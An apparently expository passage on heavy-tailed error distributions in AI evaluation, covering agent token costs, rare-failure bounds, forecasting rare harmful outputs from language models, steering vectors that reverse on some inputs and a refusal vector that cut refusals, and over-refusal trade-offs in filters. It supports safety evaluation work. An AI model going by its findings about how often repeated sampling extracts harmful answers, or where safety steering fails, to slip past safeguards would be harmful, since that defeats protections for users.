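$$P(X>x)\approx C\,x^{-\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2 .$$

A lower tail index $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance. If it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) uses a broader definition, which covers any distribution whose probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed only in this broader sense. Its variance is finite, so the usual formulas for averages work if the sample is large enough.

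A distribution can be skewed, with a longer tail on one side, without being heavy-tailed in either sense. The exponential distribution is an example. If the data are only skewed, a larger sample usually solves the problem. *Cost-effectiveness of pain management services for chronic low back pain*, a review of medical studies, cites a finding that t-tests on average costs are usually valid with more than 150 patients.

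A data mistake is a value that doesn't describe the system's behaviour, such as a log that counts the same tokens twice. Size alone is a poor way to identify such mistakes. With a power-law tail of index 1.5, the largest value is more than twice the second largest about 35% of the time, however large the sample. Among 1,000 exponential values, this happens only 0.2% of the time. A rule that deletes any value far above the rest will therefore delete genuine data, so the evaluator has to check the logs instead. Endless repetition, the likely cause of the Grok model's 870,000 tokens, is a malfunction, but its cost is real if paying users also encounter it.

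### Missing the worst 1%

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto, for which $P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha}$ when the smallest possible error is 1. The error that only a share $u$ of instances exceed is then $u^{-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha$ above 1, the worst share $s$ of instances accounts for this fraction of total error:

$$\frac{\int_0^s u^{-1/\alpha}\,du}{\int_0^1 u^{-1/\alpha}\,du}=s^{\,1-1/\alpha} .$$

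With $\alpha=1.5$, the worst 1% of instances account for $0.01^{1/3}$, or about 22%, of the total error. Suppose an intervention halves the error on every instance except those. The median falls by 50%, but the mean falls by only 39%, half of the remaining 78%.

| Distribution of errors | Share of total from the worst 1% | Fall in median | Fall in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 50% | 47% |
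| Lognormal (standard deviation of logarithm 1) | 9% | 50% | 45% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 22% | 50% | 39% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 66% | 50% | 17% |

The intervention does the same thing to 99% of instances in every row. A developer who tested it on exponential errors and deployed it on errors like those in the last row would get about a third of the expected saving.

### Averages that settle slowly

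The largest of $n$ Pareto errors with tail index $\alpha$ is typically of order $n^{1/\alpha}$, so it adds about $n^{1/\alpha-1}$ to the average. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the uncertainty of the average shrinks at the same rate. Halving it takes eight times as many instances when $\alpha=1.5$ and 2,048 times as many when $\alpha=1.1$, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

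The usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, assumes a finite variance. A Pareto distribution with $\alpha=1.1$ has a mean of 11 but no finite variance. About 90% of test sets of 100 instances drawn from it contain none of the worst 0.1% of instances, which account for 53% of total error. The expected average of such a set is only 5.1. Even if the evaluator knew the exact standard deviation for such sets, a typical interval would run from about 1.6 to 8.6 and miss the true mean. The bootstrap doesn't help, because it resamples the observed instances and can't supply the missing ones.

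In practice, resource use usually has a cap, such as a token limit, which makes the variance finite but also makes the average depend on the cap. With $\alpha=1.1$, raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 times the smallest value raises the average from 4.7 to 7.0, while the median stays at 1.9. Average resource use is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

### Search times

Gomes and colleagues studied programs that solve puzzles and scheduling problems by trying partial solutions and backtracking from dead ends. They ran a randomised program up to 10,000 times on the same problem to separate variation between runs from variation between problems. One task was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. As they added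 runs, the median quickly settled at 1, while the average kept jumping.

They then plotted the share of runs exceeding each length on logarithmic axes, where a power law gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ and an exponential tail bends downwards. They also estimated $\alpha$ with a version of the Hill estimator, which in its basic form averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest sample values to a threshold and inverts the result. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, which would imply infinite means. The true means are finite because the programs would eventually exhaust every possibility, so the power law is an approximation that holds over several orders of magnitude.

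Gomes and colleagues attribute very long runs to unlucky early choices, which suggests abandoning a long run and starting again. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were unfinished after a million, so the average was at least 50,000. If the program restarts after every 1,000 backtracks, each attempt has an 80% chance of success, so the average is at most 1,250. The chance of needing more than 10,000 backtracks is then $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

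The median does not change, because more than half the runs finish before the first restart. An evaluator who reported only medians would find no effect from an intervention that cut the average run length at least 40-fold.

### Output lengths and agent costs

The evidence for power laws in language models is weaker. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts. The longest 10% of answers accounted for 35.7% of total length, which is little evidence of a heavy tail because an exponential distribution would give 33%. The 99th percentile is stronger evidence, since it averaged 10.8 times the median, compared with 6.6 for an exponential. An exponential distribution passed a standard test of fit on only 11% of prompts, a lognormal on 60% and the heavier-tailed log-t on 93%. However, 100 answers per prompt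 are too few to show much about the longest one in 1,000.

The paper also derives a power law from the assumption that the chance of stopping at each token varies between answers and is sometimes close to zero. The same mathematics produces power laws in pass@k when success probabilities cluster near zero.

*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also describes the lengths of answers to a single prompt as heavy-tailed. In its six examples, the longest answer was two to four times the median. These ratios show considerable variation but don't establish a heavy tail, because the largest of just 16 values from an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, is typically more than four times the median.

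*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models working as coding agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per task. The task with the highest average token use took about 7 million more tokens than the task with the lowest. On a given task, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but it could use up to 30 times as many. Token use varied most between runs on the tasks that used the most tokens.

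Restarts help if a run is expensive because of bad luck, but not if the task itself is expensive. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation comes from the tasks. One probe run, costing eleven cents, predicted spending on an unseen task under other instructions and effort settings to within about 36%, compared with 161% without the probe. But Bai and colleagues found signs of waste within tasks. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and the expensive runs more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A spending cap might prevent much of this waste, but it could also stop some runs that would have succeeded.

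### What each summary discards

The table compares two interventions on Pareto errors with index 1.5. The first halves every error except the worst 1%, as before. The second caps errors at the 99th percentile (21.5) and changes nothing else.

| Summary | Baseline | Halve all but the worst 1% | Cap the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 1.82 | 2.57 |
| Median | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.67 | 0.84 | 1.67 |
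| 90th percentile | 4.64 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 64.6 | 64.6 | 21.5 |
| Share of errors above 10 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Share of errors above 50 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0% |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines several of these summaries for agents that learn to play video games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. On a set of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, James Bond, which alone added more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean.

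The median avoids this problem but ignores nearly everything else about the scores, so an algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing its median. The median is also imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, and found that it took about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement from medians and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

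One recommended summary is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It uses the values of all the results in the middle half, so it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. But it does not reflect how bad the worst quarter is, and it misses the cap in the table completely.

Quantile differences compare the same percentile with and without the intervention. They can show that the middle of the distribution improved and the 99th percentile did not, but each difference describes only one percentile, and estimating extreme percentiles requires many instances. The mean of the worst share, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, is the average error among, for example, the worst 10% of instances. It ignores the rest of the distribution and is noisy, since the worst 1% of a 500-instance test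 set is five instances. It also inherits the infinite variance of the full distribution.

The exceedance curve discards the least information. For every error size $x$, it gives the share of instances with errors above $x$. It shows the median and other percentiles directly, and for errors that are never negative, the area under it is the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the same kind of curve for scores. One extreme run among 1,000 can move such a curve by at most 0.1 percentage points at any value of $x$. Their curves also show why different summaries ranked algorithms differently. The algorithm IQN, for instance, seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores above 2 but worse at reaching lower ones.

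Even the full error curves for baseline and intervention don't show how each instance changed. If one error rises from 1 to 100, another falls from 100 to 1, and the rest stay the same, the two curves are identical. A curve of the per-instance changes would show both movements. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports per-task changes for 27 tasks that agents performed on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. With the cleaner code, the change in input tokens ranged from −47% to +44%, with a median of −4.5% and increases on 11 tasks. Each version had ten runs per task, but according to the paper, a change of around 10% on one task may still be noise.

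### Are robust summaries always better?

Summaries that resist extreme values, such as the median and interquartile mean, are called robust. They give stable estimates from few runs, and sometimes they are what the user needs. For example, Wang, Qian and colleagues show that the median is the best single prediction of an answer's length if the penalty is the absolute prediction error.

Someone who is affected by the total error across all answers needs the mean error, however hard it is to estimate, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of answers. The same applies in health economics. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* notes that healthcare costs are skewed and can be heavy-tailed, but that policy makers still need the average cost across the population. With costs like these, a hospital that budgeted the median cost for each patient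 would not have enough money to treat them all.

The case against robust summaries is stronger in safety evaluations. The extreme high values that the interquartile mean discards are exceptional successes in the game results, but they are the worst failures in a set of errors. If a system causes serious harm on one instance in 1,000 and none on the others, its median and interquartile mean harm are both zero, and they stay zero whether an intervention prevents that harm or makes it ten times worse.

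Agarwal and colleagues offer a summary that suits this purpose better, the optimality gap. It averages how far each score falls short of a target, such as human performance. Scores above the target count as zero shortfall, so a very high score can't offset a failure. On the Atari games, the optimality gap ranked the algorithms differently from the median and the interquartile mean. Recent algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level.

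Some heavy tails come from the choice of scale. On Procgen, another set of games, researchers often divided each score by that of a standard algorithm. This produced heavy-tailed ratios, as can happen when denominators are small. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling by the estimated minimum and maximum score for each game instead. Rescaling is better than trimming when division causes the extremes, but it does not justify choosing a scale that hides a real loss.

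### No failures in n trials

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test set at all. If a system fails with probability $\pi$, then $n$ independent trials contain no failure with probability $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials, which is the same rule of thumb that applies to problems no attempt has solved:

$$\pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

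The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact limit for small medical trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used the approximation in planning. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

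This upper limit can greatly overstate the risk if it is used as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects, some that were never observed can seem more common than they are. A test with no failures also leaves room for many failures at scale. After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%, which would allow up to 300 failures a day at a million queries a day.

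*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that near-perfect benchmark scores hide large differences in failure rates. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that succeeds 99.999% of the time, but on 1,000 questions the first would make about one mistake and the second probably none. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming the 99.9% rate takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and confirming the 99.999% rate takes 300,000.

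The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an AI judge catches only 60% of failures, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $5/n$.

The trials must also be independent draws from the intended use. Running 100 prompts 100 times each doesn't give 10,000 independent trials. If 1% of the prompts that users send always cause a failure, a set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, however often the evaluator repeats each prompt.

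### Rare outputs on the same prompt

Repeated runs reveal another kind of rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single greedy run, but to 74.0% at least once when each request was sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it answered more.

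An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of harmless requests at least once. The judge's count for Olmo is too low for it to have made errors that often on Olmo's answers, so judge errors could explain Llama's 74% only if they were much more common on Llama's answers.

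Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They steer the model towards harmful output, sample from the steered model and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the steered one. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Such methods can miss failures that the unsafe model rarely produces. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related estimator that interpolates between the original model and an unsafe model. A commenter objects that if the unsafe model's only insult is "numbskull" and the original model's is "buffoon", the method will badly underestimate how often the original model insults people.

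### Forecasting the worst case

A developer who can test 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when no sampled answer was harmful. They convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line is

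$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b .$$

Extending the line to a larger $n$ gives the forecast. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, to −2.67 at one in 10,000 and −1.78 at one in 100,000, so the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is about 1.7%.

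Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of that answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

| | Tail forecast | Lognormal forecast |
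|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt (orders of magnitude) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of prompts above a risk threshold (orders of magnitude) | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |

The lognormal forecast is fitted to all the scores instead of the top ten, and the typical prompts predicted the worst ones poorly. The tail forecast for the worst prompt was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single average is a poor summary of the forecast errors.

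Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

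They trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and makes it too low when the scores rise faster than a straight line. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set also makes the forecast too low. Such missing prompts may be why the method did better in the original tests, where one model generated all the requests for a substance from the same instruction, than it does on real prompts, which are more varied.

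A better curve can correct for the second source but not the third. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts and usually makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the scores on common prompts carry little information about that type, a forecast based only on common prompts cannot predict it.

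## Safety interventions that work in reverse on some inputs

A safety intervention can also fail on ordinary inputs, often enough to show up in a small test set. The best-documented case is the steering vector, which can strengthen a behaviour on average while weakening it on a third of inputs.

### Building and applying a steering vector

The standard method, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which the model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The short-sighted answer is option B, the 10 dollars.

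The researcher adds "B" to the end of the question, runs the model and records its activations at that letter in one chosen layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, these are 4,096 numbers from one of 32 layers. The researcher then does the same with "A" and subtracts the second list from the first. Averaging such differences over a few hundred questions gives the steering vector:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big] .$$

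Here $a(x,y)$ stands for the activations recorded for question $x$ with answer $y$, $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and $y^-$ is the other answer. The letter assigned to $y^+$ varies at random between questions, so that the vector doesn't just capture the difference between "A" and "B".

To steer the model, the developer adds $\lambda v$ to the activations in the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. A positive $\lambda$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

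### Measuring the effect on one input

Before it produces a token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit. The evaluator compares the logits of the two answers, with and without steering:

$$m(x)=\operatorname{logit}(y^+)-\operatorname{logit}(y^-),\qquad \Delta m(x)=m_{\text{steered}}(x)-m_{\text{unsteered}}(x) .$$

If $\Delta m$ is negative, steering has worked in reverse on that input. The difference $m$ is the log odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$, so $\Delta m$ is a per-instance log odds ratio. If the two answers start equally likely, a $\Delta m$ of +1 raises the probability of the target answer from 50% to 73%.

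The average of $\Delta m$ can have a different sign from the average change in the target answer's probability. Suppose steering raises $m$ from 5 to 8 on one input and lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 on another. The average shift is +1, but the average probability falls by about 12 percentage points, because the probability on the first input was already above 99% and could barely rise. A reversal can also be too small to matter in practice. For example, a fall in $m$ from 4 to 3 lowers the probability only from 98% to 95%.

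### How often steering reverses

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to examine these effects input by input across many behaviours. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice data sets, each about one trait or attitude. It measured each input at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line through the scores. An input is reversed if its line has a negative slope. Every behaviour had some reversed inputs, and several data sets had nearly half. Data sets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77).

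In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these data sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They compared seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show the behaviour, or five worked examples. Every type moved the average in the intended direction, but about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between data sets. Braun adds that it ranged from 29% to 43% between prompt types, so none of the prompt types solved the problem.

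If the effects in a data set followed a normal distribution and a third of them were reversed, their standard deviation would be 2.3 times their average. If half were reversed, the average would be zero. Random vectors should also reverse on about half the inputs, averaged over many vectors, because a small push in the opposite direction has the opposite effect. A vector that reverses on half the inputs may still have large effects on individual inputs. Tan and colleagues found that effects on the hardest data sets often formed two separate clusters, in some cases one positive and one negative.

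The share of inputs that random vectors are expected to reverse depends on how reversal is measured. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random directions reversed 60% to 86% of inputs in most of its tests. The formula, as printed, compares the probabilities of the target token and an opposing token under steering, without subtracting the same comparison for the unsteered model. An input on which the model already preferred the opposing token would then count as reversed even if the vector did nothing. Evaluators should therefore apply the same measure to random vectors of the same length before they interpret a steering vector's share of reversed inputs.

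### Why some inputs reverse

One explanation is the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked better for one target answer, "A" or "B", than for the other, and that on most data sets with yes-or-no answers, models were easier to steer towards "Yes". The bias remained even though they had balanced the training questions across these formats, and on some data sets it accounted for much of the variation between inputs.

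Suppose a vector shifts $m$ by +2 when the target answer is "Yes" and by −1 when it is "No". This would happen if the vector pushed towards the behaviour by 0.5 and towards the word "Yes" by 1.5. In a balanced test set, the push towards "Yes" cancels out, so the average of 0.5 correctly measures the push towards the behaviour. But the vector works in reverse on the half of the inputs where the target is "No", and it mostly pushes the model to answer "Yes".

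Format doesn't explain all the variation. A second explanation is that the contrasting examples' activation differences point in different directions. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the final steering vector (1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). Data sets with higher similarity had larger average effects and fewer reversed inputs. So did data sets in which the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along the steering direction.

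Disagreement also shortens the vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector equals the vector's length divided by that shared length. Braun reports that the differences were typically about twice as long as the vector on the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. These ratios correspond to average similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. In the second case, a typical difference points more than 75 degrees away from the vector.

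These findings are correlations in one model, and Braun notes that agreement and successful steering may both occur because the model has a single consistent direction for the behaviour. The findings also explain differences between data sets better than differences between inputs. Vectors built from different prompt types mostly agreed on which data sets were easy to steer, but they agreed much less on which inputs were, and some correlations across inputs were negative. A list of reversed inputs may therefore apply only to the vector used to make it, and a developer who rebuilds the vector would need to test the inputs again.

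### Could the reversals be noise?

Prediction noise is a minor concern here, although it can account for most flips between right and wrong answers, because the evaluator reads the logits directly instead of sampling an answer. If the model is undecided between two answers, $m$ is close to zero on every run, whereas a sampled answer would be right on some runs and wrong on others. Rounding differences can still change the sign of an effect very close to zero. Measuring the unsteered model twice would show which effects are too small to interpret.

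However, the measurement is precise only for one exact prompt. Where the format bias is strong, swapping options A and B could turn a reversed input into a successful one, so an evaluator who wants to make claims about the question should measure both orders and average them. Data noise also remains, and with 500 test questions it gives a reversed share of one third a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points.

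### Predicting when steering will work

Two studies from 2026 looked for signs that a developer could check before relying on a steering vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. If this produces the right answer at some layer, a vector added there should be able to change the answer, because the output step can decode the concept from that layer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, a pair's highest logit lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For example, steering worked well for continents and hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even.

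Billa had to give all the concepts similar templates and balanced answers to get this result. Across concepts with more varied formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The method also predicts which concepts and layers a developer can steer, but not on which inputs steering will have the opposite effect.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, come closer to predicting outcomes for individual inputs. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. An AI judge labelled each response as successful, too weakly steered to show the concept, or too strongly steered to answer the prompt coherently. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23% across models and methods, though these averages include strengths that were clearly too low or too high.

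They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's activations during the first few tokens. On concepts absent from its training data, it reached an F1 score of about 0.7, averaged over the three labels. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) A developer could use such a classifier to stop a failing response early. But the "too weak" label covers responses in which steering had no effect and responses in which it worked in reverse, so the classifier can't distinguish the two.

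### From answer letters to written responses

A shift in the logits of two letters is only indirect evidence about the whole responses that users read. Tan and colleagues defend the measure by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice and open-ended results generally agreed. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also found that averaging activation differences was the best method on most data sets in both settings, with GPT-4 rating the written responses. This supports using multiple-choice tests to compare methods, but it doesn't show that the same inputs reverse in both settings.

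In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four models and seven behaviours and found that the effects of steering on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free text. Free text can also be misjudged because, according to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge may count as a successful case of hallucination.

An intervention's average effect on written responses can also be the opposite of what was intended. Azizi and colleagues built vectors to make three models refuse harmful requests more often and scored 50 responses in each condition. The ranges in the table cover different layers.

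| Model | Refusals without steering | With the standard vector | With the corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The correction removes the part of the vector that lies along a few directions in which tiny changes have large and erratic effects on the output. This part makes up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Subtracting the standard vector at one Qwen layer gave a refusal rate of 68%, still below the 78% without steering, so the vector wasn't simply pointing the wrong way.

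The totals can be used to calculate limits on how many individual responses changed. If both refusal rates cover the same 50 requests, a fall from 78% to 36% means that the standard vector stopped the model from refusing between 21 and 32 requests that it had previously refused. With the corrected vector, the refusal rate was 98%, so this can have happened for at most one request.

The measured effect also depends on how refusals are detected. On Mistral-7B, the corrected vector raised the refusal rate from 12% to between 36% and 62%, but these figures come mainly from searching for typical refusal phrases. An AI judge put the unsteered rate at 52%, so some of the apparent gain may come from the model wording its refusals more typically rather than refusing more often.

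### Blocked and over-refused requests

Refusal rates on harmful requests don't show how many harmless requests a system refuses. Azizi and colleagues included a control for this with XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. The two counts need to stay separate, because a single score depends on the mix of prompts. If a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and a filter blocks a share $B$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of harmless ones, the share of requests it handles correctly is

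$$hB+(1-h)(1-F) .$$

The following hypothetical example compares a strict filter, which blocks 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, with a lenient filter, which blocks 70% and 1%.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Strict filter | Lenient filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 99% |

The strict filter is better on a balanced test set, the lenient one is better when 10% of requests are harmful, and having no filter is best when only 1% are. Each filter behaves the same in every row. The two filters score equally when about 26% of requests are harmful.

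The score also treats a missed harmful request as no worse than a refused harmless one, which few developers would accept. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a missed one is $C$ times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. The lenient filter is then better than no filter if $C$ is above 1.4, and the strict filter is better than the lenient one if $C$ is above about 36. To make this comparison with their own values of $h$ and $C$, readers need both rates, not just the combined score.

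Each rate is an average over many kinds of prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* showed with its chemistry questions that the false-alarm rate can vary between kinds of prompt. The share of harmful requests blocked can also vary by category, so a filter with a high overall rate can still miss most of the harmful requests in one category.

### When the average is the right measure

The average is the right safety measure when harms are small, similar in severity and spread over many interchangeable inputs. Suppose a developer uses steering to make a chatbot less curt. Someone who sends it hundreds of messages experiences roughly the average effect, so slightly curter replies to a third of them are acceptable if the rest improve by more. The evaluation should average the harm itself, such as the share of curt replies, because the average logit shift can rise even when more replies are curt.

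This reasoning fails when the losses fall on particular people or on more serious cases. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, steering cuts the chance of harmful advice from 2% to 1% in 990 and raises it from 2% to 50% in the other 10, where the user is in a crisis. The expected number of harmful replies falls from 20 to about 15, but steering still does more harm than good if harmful advice is more than about twice as bad for someone in a crisis. A developer who can recognise these conversations should switch steering off in them, which would cut the expected number to about 10.

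Only 1% of inputs are reversed in this example, so reporting that share would not reveal the problem either. The share is most useful when any reversal is a serious failure, for example if a vector meant to prevent dangerous medical advice makes such advice more likely. When severity or the future mix of prompts is uncertain, the result for the worst category is more informative. None of these measures is enough for severe failures too rare to appear in the test set.

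The worst category in a test will usually look worse than it is because of regression to the mean. If a system fails on 10% of prompts in each of 20 categories, and the evaluator tests 50 prompts per category, the worst category will typically have a measured failure rate of about 18%.

Raj applies a worst-category rule to the side effects of steering. A steering strength is acceptable only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays above a set threshold on each of three general benchmarks, so a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions, where they had to meet the same threshold and still change the behaviour as intended. Only 37.5% passed when the permitted loss was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three.

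Many of the failures at the one-point limit may reflect small samples. With 1,500 questions per benchmark, if steering changes whether the answer is right on 2% of them, the lower confidence limit is about 0.7 points below the observed change, so a setting with no true effect on accuracy would often fail. Some settings that met the limits still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover. A worst-category rule therefore protects only the categories that the evaluator included.

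## Who benefits: methods from clinical trials

A worst-category rule depends on how the evaluator divides up the inputs. Medical researchers must likewise choose how to group patients when they try to find out which ones a treatment helps. They call variation in a treatment's effect across patients heterogeneity of treatment effect, and many distrust both a trial's average result and the subgroup tables that usually accompany it.

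### Averages that fit nobody

Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, use three hypothetical trials to explain the problem. In each, a treatment removes 25% of every patient's risk of a bad outcome, and a quarter of the patients start with a much higher risk than the rest. In the second and third trials, the treatment also seriously harms 2 patients in 1,000 each year, which adds one percentage point to everyone's risk over five years. The number needed to treat is how many patients doctors must treat to prevent one bad outcome, or 1 divided by the fall in risk.

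| Trial | Patients | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | All | 8% | 6% | 50 |
| | Lower-risk three quarters | 4% | 3% | 100 |
| | Higher-risk quarter | 20% | 15% | 20 |
| Small harm | All | 8% | 7% | 100 |
| | Lower-risk three quarters | 4% | 4% | No benefit |
| | Higher-risk quarter | 20% | 16% | 25 |
| Small harm, more unequal risks | All | 9% | 7.75% | 80 |
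| | Lower-risk three quarters | 2% | 2.5% | Net harm |
| | Higher-risk quarter | 30% | 23.5% | 15 |

(For the higher-risk quarter in the second trial, the paper prints 20, but a fall of four points gives 25.)

In the first trial, the overall figure of 50 fits neither group. In the third, the treatment looks beneficial although it raises the risk for three quarters of the patients. A treatment that removes a quarter of the baseline risk $r$ and adds one percentage point breaks even when $0.25r=0.01$, or $r=4\%$. A checking step that corrects some answers and corrupts others has a similar break-even condition.

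"Worse off" here describes the group's risk. Most of its members would have the same outcome with or without the treatment. Among 1,000 lower-risk patients in the third trial, the treatment prevents about 5 bad outcomes and causes about 10.

Patients' risks often differ this much in real trials. Kent and colleagues report that the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk often has 5 to 20 times as many bad outcomes as the quarter with the lowest.

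### One variable at a time

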